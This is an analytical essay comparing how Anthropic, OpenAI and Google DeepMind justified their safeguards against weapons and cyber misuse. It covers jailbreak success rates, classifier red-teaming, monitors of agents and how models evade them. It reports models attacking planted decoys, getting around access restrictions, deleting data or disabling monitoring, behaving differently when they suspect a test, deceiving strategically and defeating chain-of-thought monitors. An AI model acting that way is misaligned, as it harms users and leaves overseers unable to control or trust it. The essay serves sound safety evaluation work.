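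To show that it could repair such weaknesses quickly, Anthropic divided about 16,000 red-teaming prompts into an earlier and a later half. It used a language model to write variations on the earlier attacks and trained the classifier on the results. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but false alarms on one set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, though releasing it to users could take days. The later attacks probably resembled the earlier ones, since both came from the same red-teaming exercise, and Anthropic expected some future methods to get around this kind of repair.

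### Seven routes to help and one estimate

Anthropic then considered seven ways in which a malicious person might obtain lasting help from the model:

1. They use an effective universal jailbreak that is publicly known.
2. They discover one themselves and keep it secret.
3. They get a secret one from somebody else, for instance on a black market.
4. They abuse a vetted user's exemption, perhaps by stealing that user's credentials.
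5. They steal the model weights.
6. Another thief steals the weights and makes an unprotected copy widely available.
7. They ask a series of harmless-looking questions that add up to dangerous help.

Anthropic considered the first route by far the most important and judged the other six unlikely. For example, someone who found a jailbreak and kept it secret would have to use it for weeks before any bounty hunter or hobbyist found it too. Someone who bought a jailbreak would also risk being detected. To steal the weights, an attacker would have to get past the ASL-3 security controls, although Anthropic had narrowed that standard the same month.

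Anthropic's argument about secret jailbreaks assumes that other people will soon find the same weakness, but they might find different ones. Anthropic responds that fixing one kind of jailbreak often strengthens the classifiers against unrelated kinds, which it says Sharma and colleagues had observed. A stronger reason for confidence is that the person misusing a secret jailbreak would have to be a biology novice who is also a skilled jailbreaker or knows one. Such people exist, and the report does not estimate how many.

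Anthropic gave a figure for only the first of the seven routes. It expected an effective public jailbreak to be available on one day in every five to ten, or less often, because such jailbreaks are hard to find, few people have an incentive to look for them, and the company would probably notice and fix them quickly. The published report does not show how Anthropic got from these reasons to that figure.

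### What one open day in ten would mean

Suppose an effective jailbreak is available on 10% of days, with each day independent of the others. Someone who checks every day for 30 days has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of finding one at least once, and would find one on three days on average. If a jailbreak is available on 20% of days, the chance rises to 99.9% and the average to six days.

These odds offer almost no protection against someone who needs only one good session with the model, but they make continuous help difficult to get. A novice who gets stuck on a day when no jailbreak is available has to wait, and last week's jailbreak may no longer work.

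The days would not be independent, because a jailbreak keeps working until somebody fixes it. One day in ten is about 36 days a year. If these came in one stretch, a person active for a randomly chosen 30 days would have only about an 18% chance of encountering it, but anyone who did could receive weeks of unbroken help. Anthropic's estimate is consistent with both independent days and a single stretch, but a single stretch is much worse for an argument that depends on interruption. The speed of repair therefore matters more than the average share of days affected. A ten-day repair would still leave time for dozens of queries, and a fundamental weakness that took months to fix would defeat the argument.

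Anthropic accepted that a novice might quickly get a complete plan from the model and carry it out alone. It provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis, reasoning that a person with months to spend would benefit far more from continuing advice than from one short exchange. It added that the classifiers also block brief requests and that most jailbreaks make the model's answers worse, but conceded that it was harder to be sure of the protection in these cases. It did not read the standard as requiring strong assurance against them.

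The virus-planning trial casts some doubt on this answer. Participants with an unprotected model wrote significantly better plans after no more than 16 hours, so a user can get at least some of the benefit quickly and keep a saved plan after losing access. Carrying out a plan is much harder than writing one, though, and Anthropic's experts expected novices to keep running into trouble in the laboratory. If they are right, losing access would hurt a novice just when help was most valuable. The trial did not test this because it involved no laboratory work. For short-term help, Anthropic's case therefore rests mainly on the claim that jailbreaks degrade answers, and the best evidence for that is a trial of one jailbreak.

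### Later tests of the classifiers

Further red-teaming showed that the classifiers were weaker than the first studies had suggested. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) reported tests of a system with the original design, one classifier for prompts and one for answers. Red-teamers found four jailbreaks that got answers to all eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. By their own estimates, they needed 27 hours on average, compared with about 50 in the public challenge. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the questions and rewards differed, but they fit Anthropic's earlier warning that smaller classifiers might be less robust.

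Cunningham and colleagues then built a replacement. A detector that needs very little compute reads the main model's internal activity during every conversation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier. In a trial on real traffic from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system would have refused 0.05% of requests. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness and no jailbreak that worked on all eight questions.

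The new system is probably a real improvement, but its test was smaller than the one that found the old system's weaknesses. The four universal jailbreaks in the old system turned up in about 695,000 attempts. At that rate, the new test's 198,000 attempts would produce about one, and the chance of finding none would be roughly one in three even if the new system were no stronger. Experts from outside the bounty programme had also found universal jailbreaks in an intermediate version, though only with substantial effort and automated tools. The new system's low running cost and low rate of mistaken refusals are better established. They also matter for safety, because they make it practical for a developer to run such a classifier on all its traffic.

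### The risk reports and an eleven-month gap

When Anthropic adopted version 3 of its policy in February 2026, it moved the argument about safeguards into its Risk Reports. The first report, centred on Claude Opus 4.6, assessed known chemical and biological weapons separately from novel ones, which could be far more destructive than past catastrophes. Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible" and relied on the same ASL-3 protections. It rated the risk from novel weapons low but with substantial uncertainty. Its summary listed only one current safeguard against novel weapons, continued monitoring of the model's abilities, because Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet give meaningful help with them.

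The February report also assessed all of Anthropic's models, including those the company used only internally and older ones without ASL-3 protection. For each danger, it considered both the risk that Anthropic added and the risk if every developer behaved the same way. The outside review by METR (2026) covered only the section on automated research.

Anthropic introduced its weapons classifiers in May 2025, but they did not run on its contractors' conversations with the models until April 2026. The second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, disclosed this serious lapse, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the blog ai.rud.is, links the lapse to a worse rating for known weapons, though one no higher than "low".

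The lapse bears directly on the 2025 argument. In a footnote to the safeguards report, Anthropic had said that any period with its output classifiers down would be like one with a universal jailbreak available, only worse, and that it expected such periods to be rare. For the contractors, the protection was missing every day for eleven months. This was less dangerous than a similar gap on the public website would have been, because contractors are a much smaller group and the company presumably knows who they are. But Anthropic had planned to check that its safeguards worked consistently across its products, and it took most of a year to find that a stream of traffic lacked them. Red-teaming would not have revealed this, since red-teamers attack the classifiers that are switched on.

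### The judgments on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, with extra safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went to a small number of trusted partners.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair applies two thresholds. CB-1, which is close to the old ASL-3 threshold, concerns models that can help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, and a model reaches it when it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

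Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1, though it said it was difficult to be fully confident either way. It concluded that the model fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". Testers found the model poor at open-ended invention and at recovering from critical errors. Its strongest result came from an exercise with a beneficial aim, protecting a crop against a hypothetical disease. Six teams each paired a biologist with an expert in using AI. Two of the three teams with a general biologist outperformed all three teams with a plant specialist. The teams had 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

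Anthropic thought that the model might already replace world-class experts in a few areas, and that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic therefore added safeguards against novel weapons, even though it had judged the model to be below the threshold. When the new biology classifiers flag a request, a weaker Claude model answers instead.

According to the system card, a highly capable state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of accessing the unprotected model's biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights. Anthropic did not believe such states were prioritising this. It rated the overall risk from novel weapons as low, though higher than for any earlier model, and left a fuller discussion of the remaining risk to a later Risk Report.

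### Why Anthropic suspended Fable 5

Three days after the launch, the US Department of Commerce placed export controls on both models, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The order was prompted by a weakness in the safeguards against cyberattacks, not those against biological or chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also produced code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique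 in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

This is Anthropic's own account, and the company had an interest in describing the weakness as minor. It also reported that government testers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government acted over a jailbreak that the company's ASL-3 approach to weapons would not have aimed to stop, because the jailbreak was narrow rather than universal. Anthropic concluded that the industry needed a common scale for jailbreaks and proposed scoring each by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can obtain it.

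### How the published reasoning changed

Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. This made the safeguard easy to defend, because a classifier that blocks nearly everything in a field is unlikely to miss a dangerous request by drawing the line in the wrong place. On 7 August Anthropic narrowed the block, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that requests passed to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained restricted. The company had consulted experts, rewritten the classifier's rules and verified that it would still "generally trigger" on harmful material. Anthropic did not publish a figure for how much misuse the narrower classifier caught, although in 2025 it had published blocking rates for each of its main tests.

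Anthropic now publishes far more about what its models can do, and its Risk Reports consider dangers that the 2025 report left out. But it now gives less public reasoning at release about whether its weapons safeguards work. The 2025 safeguards report covered the threat, the tests and the possible failures when Opus 4 came out. The summary for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists the protections against known weapons in one sentence and refers readers to the previous Risk Report for the reasoning. The next Risk Report came out more than nine weeks after the launch. The Long-Term Benefit Trust had not asked for an outside review of it, as the commentator thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

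Anthropic's judgments on the two thresholds have stayed the same since June. In July it treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty", and released the general version, Fable 5.1, with the biological safeguards it was already using. MCNAIR, an outside group that examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, objected that the CB-2 judgment depends on evaluations that need a lot of human labour.

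In September, Anthropic (2026) published some evidence from actual use, describing malicious operations it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including attempts at biological misuse. Only one of the cases involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. Such cases can show that the monitoring catches real people attempting misuse, which Anthropic had to assume in its 2025 argument, but not how many others it misses.

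## How did OpenAI argue that its safeguards were enough?

OpenAI first had to argue that its safeguards were sufficient in July 2025, for biological and chemical weapons, and again in February 2026, for cyberattacks. Its most detailed published case is for GPT-6 Astra, the first model at its Critical threshold, which it released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI keeps the full safeguards report private because parts of it could help attackers, but its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a summary.

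### Biology, from ChatGPT agent to Astra

ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice make a weapon. In June 2025, as its models approached the threshold, the company had begun planning stronger safeguards, wider testing and tighter security. For the release, it combined refusal training, classifiers and monitors that checked conversations, and enforcement against abusive accounts. Outside red-teamers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, reported jailbreaks that OpenAI then worked to fix. OpenAI concluded that these layers together sufficiently minimized the risk, as its framework required.

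Astra reached High in this field too, and OpenAI explained its reasoning in more detail. Astra exceeded OpenAI's warning scores on three of four tests of laboratory troubleshooting. Because the model now refuses many such questions, OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer to get an upper estimate of its ability. Astra stayed below the warning scores on four further tests aimed at the Critical threshold.

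OpenAI expects would-be attackers to probe the model persistently for information that has both harmless and harmful uses. It worries less about a single answer slipping past one layer, because it thinks an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help with problems at several stages. It therefore designed the safeguards to create "meaningful friction" through refusals, blocks and bans. Anthropic made much the same assumption for Claude Opus 4, but also described the consultations behind it and discussed what would happen if a novice needed only one good session. OpenAI calls its assumption a hypothesis. It built three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and attacker, and showed them only to selected outside experts.

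The test results are strong, but it is hard to estimate risk from them. When other AI models wrote jailbreaks for biological requests, Astra refused 97% to 98% of them, compared with 6% to 10% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested a version of Astra with its safeguards on, the model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and answered 95.3% of harmless ones, down from 99%.

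About one in six requests on SecureBio's list still got an answer. Some of those answers may reflect a disagreement about which requests should be refused, since SecureBio chose the list. SecureBio had also noted in its assessment of the previous model that the answers that get through vary greatly in risk. 82.9% may be adequate if most of them contain textbook material, but it may not be if a few would solve the hardest problem in a weapons project.

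### From High to Critical in cybersecurity

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Critics disputed whether the release met all the framework's conditions, but its safeguards against misuse followed the pattern already used in biology. OpenAI has strengthened these safeguards with each launch. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read the model's internal activity and extended its protection against universal jailbreaks that automated red-teaming had found.

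Astra then moved from a suspected Critical model to a released one in 27 days.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability, and paused internal Astra work that fell short of new security rules |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, with its largest planned run still on hold |
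| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Declared Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra and published the system card |

According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required the first step, which was to slow development until OpenAI had the right safeguards, although the company had still not written the Critical standard that the framework calls for. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that this was the first time the company had paused any part of AI development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the break-in had made the work more urgent. Fortune also reported that OpenAI had already determined that Astra posed a Critical risk. In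 its own post that day, OpenAI said only that Astra "may" meet the threshold.

The eventual finding relied heavily on tests in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra without giving it ideas or directing its research. Astra built a working attack on a hardened web browser in 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this copy lacked some of the browser's normal protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security firm, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. People could therefore reasonably disagree about how far past the threshold Astra is, and that distance affects how strong its safeguards need to be.

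In the same post, OpenAI announced the Critical finding and its judgment that the safeguards were sufficient. It was still running a new wave of red-teaming with its latest automated attackers, and it promised to publish the details at launch. Several outside organisations had already tested Astra, but the public did not see the evidence until the day the model came out.

### Stopping malicious users

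OpenAI's safeguards had to cover two pathways to severe cyber harm. In the first, malicious people use Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems, or to run whole attacks against them. In the second, Astra takes a harmful action that no authorized user asked for.

When assessing malicious users, OpenAI considers whole operations and campaigns, because an attacker can split an attack into steps that each look harmless and spread them over several accounts. Its worst cases are a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions of dollars.

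OpenAI uses several safeguards against requests for dangerous cyber help. It trained Astra to refuse them. A fast classifier passes conversations about cybersecurity or biology to a second model, which is trained to reason about OpenAI's rules and can block the answer. In higher-risk settings, detectors also monitor Astra's internal activity as it writes and pause the answer while another check determines whether it is harmful. OpenAI may move accounts used for repeated attempts to a stricter version of the model, remove their access to its advanced abilities or ban them. OpenAI reserves the most sensitive cyber help for vetted users.

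OpenAI's main result comes from testing Astra's refusal training without the classifiers. Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker facing the full product, which includes the classifiers, should succeed less often than these numbers suggest.

However, the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol overstates Astra's improvement. OpenAI acknowledges that it designed the prompts to defeat earlier models, so an earlier model was likely to score low. To check that Astra could resist more than familiar attacks, the company took half the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used in Astra's training. This makes the improvement more convincing, but the test doesn't show how Astra would do against attackers who spend months studying it. On conversations drawn from real use, Astra's average safety score in cybersecurity was slightly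 lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's, 0.970 against 0.983, where 1 means fully safe.

A refusal rate also means less when attackers can keep trying. Suppose each jailbreak has an independent 8.5% chance of working, as the 91.5% figure implies. Someone who tries ten has about a 59% chance (1 − 0.915^10) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, most people can't write jailbreaks as good as those in this test, and attacking a bank successfully takes far more than one forbidden answer. But the calculation shows why refusal training alone can't support the argument. The classifiers have to catch most of what gets past it, or account enforcement has to stop people before they have made many attempts.

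Red-teaming of the complete system is therefore more relevant, but OpenAI mostly published descriptions of it. The company retested previously reported jailbreaks, and systematic variations on them, using a benchmark in which models turn known software flaws into working attacks. None of the jailbreaks produced a successful attack. When OpenAI searched for new techniques, it found jailbreaks that could be used to get help with developing attacks, and it added protections against them. Four private red-teaming firms, which could see which layer had blocked each attempt, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

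OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated red-teaming used 200,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip), counting only the computing power that Astra itself consumed. That is a large effort, and the attackers had an advantage over outsiders because they could read Astra's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. But the figure measures how much computing power OpenAI used in the search, not how long an attacker would need to find a jailbreak, and OpenAI says it wants to make that time long. Anthropic's estimate of 33 hours or more for each successful participant in its public challenge was cruder, but it was an estimate of attacker time. OpenAI also described no test of an attack divided among several accounts, although its threat model includes that possibility.

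### Stopping actions nobody asked for

For unauthorized actions by the model, OpenAI relies mainly on alignment, with monitoring as the second layer.

The most striking evidence comes from a test OpenAI developed after the Hugging Face break-in. The test used the hardest problems from the cyber evaluation its agents were working on during the break-in, and planted decoys in the surrounding systems. A model that failed to solve its assigned problem could get a prize by attacking a decoy instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack a decoy in 56% of tests. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of tests. OpenAI did not build training exercises around such decoys, so the result probably reflects something more general than practice for the test.

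It is still a narrow test, with two planted services and one kind of task. OpenAI acknowledges that a result of zero does not establish that Astra will respect every boundary in the real world. In a different test, Astra tried to get around warnings or access restrictions during ordinary professional work 19% of the time, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of these situations were low-stakes. The UK's AI Security Institute also found that Astra exceeded its authorized scope in simulated cyber evaluations.

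OpenAI then estimated how Astra would behave when OpenAI staff used it for programming. It took 54,218 past tasks, replayed each up to the final step, and let Astra finish them in a simulated workspace. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 cases of seriously unwanted behaviour, such as deleting data without permission or disabling a monitoring system, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, there would be about 630 such cases in a million similar tasks. None of Astra's flagged cases appeared to be part of a larger plan to act against its instructions.

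This simulation is closer to actual use than the decoy test, but it measures overreach by an overeager assistant, which is much less serious than the severe harm the framework covers. Fewer flags probably mean a lower chance of severe harm, since both depend on whether a model respects limits, but OpenAI gives no way to estimate that chance from the flags. In 9.6% of the simulated tasks, Astra also voiced a suspicion that it might be in a test, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If it behaves better when it suspects a test, the figures are too favourable. OpenAI checked by excluding every task in which either model had voiced such a suspicion, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. The check cannot exclude tasks in which a model suspected a test without saying so.

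The second layer is a monitor that reviews Astra's reasoning and actions whenever customers use the model with tools, and can pause or end the conversation. OpenAI based it on the internal system that already monitors all of Astra's tool use. Before employees could use Astra widely as a coding agent, the company also required the model to pass alignment tests and restricted its use for a period. OpenAI encrypted the model's saved copies and tightened access to them.

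The external monitor runs alongside Astra's work without holding up each action, so harm can occur before it intervenes. OpenAI concedes that the monitor may also miss some misbehaviour. When outside developers connect to Astra in a way that keeps no record linking one request to the next, the monitor can raise alerts but cannot follow the whole task or pause it automatically. OpenAI also reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor.

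Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products in July would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. If so, the agents got out because OpenAI had not applied those safeguards to the evaluation. This is a good reason to monitor all of Astra's tool use, and it means OpenAI's argument depends as much on where the safeguards are running as on how well they score. Anthropic's eleven-month gap in contractor traffic was a similar failure.

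### From the test results to "sufficiently minimize"

On 1 September OpenAI stated, "we believe Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Two days later it published a system card with much of the information a reader would need to assess that belief. In it, OpenAI describes the two pathways and the safeguards on each, reports many test results, and openly acknowledges that the tests leave some questions unanswered.

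OpenAI does not publicly explain how it got from its results to its conclusion. It states no pass mark for any safeguard, such as a minimum refusal rate or a maximum time to stop an attack in progress, and it does not assess the residual risk, even qualitatively. Its framework calls for both, and the private report may well contain them. OpenAI says the report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient, so someone presumably compared the evidence with some idea of what would be sufficient.

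Other releases do little to clarify what that idea was. On 22 September OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it rated High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. On the same cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8% of requests and GPT-6 Luna 87.5%, and OpenAI also judged their safeguards sufficient. Accepting a lower refusal rate from a less dangerous model makes sense, but OpenAI did not explain whether 79.8% would have been too low for Astra, or whether the refusal rate had much influence on either decision.

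This strengthens the complaint about the missing level of assurance that AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks developers' safety practices, made in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The published case for releasing Astra, a far more dangerous model than any before it, still includes no level of assurance, so a defender can no longer answer, as they could have in 2025, that OpenAI will supply the missing detail once a dangerous model arrives.

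OpenAI argues that the right safeguards depend on the case, so it adapts them to each model's capabilities, operating environment and level of risk. Under its framework, it assesses how likely severe harm is in the planned deployment, taking the safeguards into account. There are good reasons not to hold every model to the same fixed number. A refusal rate of 90% might be ample for a model that only a few vetted hospitals can use, but nearly worthless for one whose weights anybody can download and retrain. A fixed number could also encourage a company to improve its score while neglecting the danger the score was supposed to represent.

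When a company decides case by case, its reasoning in each case matters more. If a rule said that any model above a certain refusal rate was safe enough, outsiders could just check the rate. Without such a rule, they need to know how the company weighed the evidence. OpenAI promised in the introduction to its framework to explain how it would "show externally that the safeguards are sufficient". Protecting potential victims is a good reason to withhold the details of a jailbreak or a weapons scenario, but a much weaker reason to withhold a sentence on how likely the company thinks a catastrophe is with the safeguards in place, or on which result would have led it to delay the release.

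### After the release

On 9 September OpenAI revised the alignment section of the system card. It clarified which tests it had built after training Astra, said more about their limitations, and added that the lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. OpenAI now described the evidence for release more cautiously but did not change its decision.

Later that month OpenAI put Astra to a new use in "dots", always-on agents that have their own cloud computers, handle recurring work and follow up by email or text message. An agent doing long-running work may forget the limits of each task as it moves to the next. OpenAI tested for this by giving Astra a series of related tasks, often changing what it was permitted to do without explicitly announcing the change. It found no severe breaches. However, the share of runs in which Astra moderately overstepped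 its task rose from 8.6% to 19.7% when the number of tasks between the first and the last increased from five to ten. Evidence from short tasks evidently can't be applied to long ones without further testing, and OpenAI deserves credit for doing some of that testing before the launch.

OpenAI reached the opposite decision about Astra's successor. On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. This is evidence that OpenAI can judge safeguards insufficient even for a product it wants to sell, which nobody could have inferred from approvals alone. It also suggests that staying within scope is a real condition for release. But Astra had also tried to get around restrictions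 in some tests and was still approved, so OpenAI must have seen a difference of degree between the two models. It has not said how much overreach would block a release.

A safety case, as Feakins and colleagues use the term, would have to include an argument connecting the evidence to the claim of acceptable safety. Astra's public record lacks that argument. In September, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation for frontier training, which would apply this discipline well before release, at the stage where its own agents had caused trouble in July. When OpenAI explained why it had restarted its largest reinforcement learning run in August, it wrote only that the new safety and security requirements were in place.

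## What do Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI publish in support of their safeguards?

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has made the biggest change in what it publishes. In 2025 it named the safeguards on its Gemini models but gave no results for how well they stopped weapons requests. Its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon has whole chapters on testing safeguards against such requests. Meta, the owner of Facebook, grades the risk that remains after its safeguards are applied. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has set numerical pass marks, which is rarer.

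### What an alert at Google sets off

Google sets an alert threshold below each critical capability level, which is meant to trigger an alert before a model can reach the critical level unnoticed between two full assessments. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) then requires the company to assess how close the model is to the critical level, analyse the risk with internal and external experts as needed, and write a response plan. Most plans consist mainly of safeguards. But if Google finds the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level, it may move the alert threshold instead, so an alert does not oblige it to add any particular protection.

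Google automatically considers a model acceptable for release if it reaches no critical or tracked level. If a model reaches a critical level for misuse, Google has to judge that its safeguards have brought the residual risk "to an acceptable level" and that the weights are secure enough. It can consider how well the safeguards work, how widely it plans to release the model, what rival models offer, and how often people have attempted this kind of misuse. Google gives no figure for acceptable risk and acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

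The safety case goes to "the appropriate governance function" inside Google. If a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google aims to share relevant information with governments. The public normally sees a model card or a framework report, which Google writes separately from the safety case.

### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and the unpublished safety case

In August 2025 Deep Think became the first Gemini model to set off the alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), eight Google experts and seven outsiders worked through attack scenarios with the model and estimated that it gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of an attack. Google could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the critical level, so it released the model with extra safeguards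 as a precaution.

The safeguards included measures to block answers that would materially help an attacker, limits on requests per user, and the closure of abusive accounts. An automated system also reviewed conversations afterwards and passed suspicious ones to human experts. Like Anthropic and OpenAI, Google assumed that an attacker would need many exchanges with the model, which gives the company many chances to detect the attack. Because the review happens afterwards, it can't stop the first few answers from reaching the attacker.

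Red teams tested the safeguards continually, including against universal jailbreaks. Google published no results, so outsiders cannot tell how long a jailbreak took to find. The card contains automated scores for general content safety, but those tests cover topics like hate speech and harassment and provide little information about weapons.

Google concluded, "based on an internal safety case", that the safeguards "address the risks we have identified". Its Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal body that also makes release decisions, reviewed the safety case before launch. Google published some of the information behind the safety case but not the argument itself, so a reader can see that there was monitoring, for example, but not how much of the risk Google expected it to remove.

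### Gemini 3 Pro and the alert that went away

Three months later, Google found that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any critical level or even set off the weapons alert. From further analysis, the company had also concluded that Deep Think had been below the critical level after all. Yet Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on a laboratory biology benchmark and about as well on a virology troubleshooting test.

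Part of the explanation is that Google had revised its framework in September 2025. The old critical level concerned significant help with scientific procedures that would substantially increase a poorly resourced attacker's ability to cause mass casualties. The new one concerns help that leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) calls the new approach better calibrated to real-world harm. This aim is reasonable, since a model can be good at biology questions without making an attack any likelier. But Google also describes its estimates of expected harm as highly uncertain, because there is so little historical data. The new alert measures something more relevant, but it is harder for anyone outside Google to check.

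Gemini 3 Pro triggered the cyber alert. It solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, compared with six for the Gemini 2.5 models, but none of 13 newer challenges that simulate a complete attack. Google treated its failure on the newer challenges as confirmation that the model was below the critical level.

Google then judged Gemini 3 Pro "acceptable for deployment" because it had found that the model reached no critical level, so the decision didn't formally depend on the safeguards. Google kept them anyway and assessed that those against cyberattacks substantially reduced the risk, but again gave no figure. It did explain that the model may give abstract or textbook answers but should refuse concrete help with an attack.

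Google was more open about its reasoning on what the model might do on its own. Outside testers had found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google replied that this was unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was not good enough at hiding its actions or working out its own situation. It had solved one of four stealth challenges and three of 11 on situational awareness. Outsiders can follow this argument and dispute it, but it would no longer hold for a model that was good at stealth.

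### Gemini 4 Argon

Google could no longer make that argument for Argon. According to a summary of Google's findings quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company cannot rule out that the model without safeguards is approaching three thresholds. Two are critical levels, for cyberattacks and for biological weapons information. The third is the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, where a model might undermine or evade human oversight unless the developer adds safeguards.

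The framework requires a safety case for a model that has reached a critical level. The summary's word "approaching" leaves it unclear whether Google considered the requirement to apply.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is 217 pages long and has the chapters that the 2025 documents lacked. Google evaluates how well its safeguards cover dangerous requests in cybersecurity and the weapons fields, and how well they resist jailbreaks, which it rates by severity. Google now publishes the kind of evidence that Anthropic published for Opus 4 and OpenAI for Astra. Thezvi welcomed the report's length but found it frustrating, because it gave no way to interpret many of the scores, and because Google sometimes switched the older model it compared Argon with so that Argon always came out ahead. Google's model card for Argon adds that red-teaming results "satisfied required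 launch thresholds", which implies that the company has pass marks of some kind, but the card doesn't state them.

Gemini 4 Argon's safeguards against misuse include classifiers, probes that read the model's internal activity, and monitors that read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). Google claims that the model blocks more weapons-related prompts than its predecessors, according to Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*.

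To guard against danger from the model itself, Google now relies on training Argon to respect limits and on monitoring what it does. One monitor reads the reasoning and actions of Argon agents and can alert a response team. Google avoids training the model against this monitor, since that might teach it to hide its reasoning. Thezvi reports that Argon can often defeat such monitoring when it is motivated to, though doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. This gives some protection, because the most damaging projects are presumably hard. Still, the argument is weaker than the one for Gemini 3 Pro, which was unable to hide well. Google's report includes an overall assessment of the risk of losing control of its models and lists the key assumptions separately, which should help critics find the weak points.

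Google released Argon in two stages. On 30 September it gave vetted cyber defenders access through its Fairwind Program (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). It planned to use their feedback to strengthen the safeguards before widening access, according to BOL News (*Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*). Google made Argon generally available on 13 October, the same day it published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Google explains in its safety report that it added safeguards in response to Argon's new capabilities "to ensure our model remains safe to use".

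Two weeks after that, Google announced a successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, which would go first to a select group of security experts. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reports that Carbon builds on the same safety measures as Argon and that Google describes its cyber abilities as state of the art. Some of the evidence for Argon should also apply to Carbon, such as tests of classifiers that run outside the model. Evidence about what Argon refuses, or how it behaves when it works alone, is a much less reliable guide to Carbon, because those behaviors are specific to each model.

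### Meta's grade for the remaining risk

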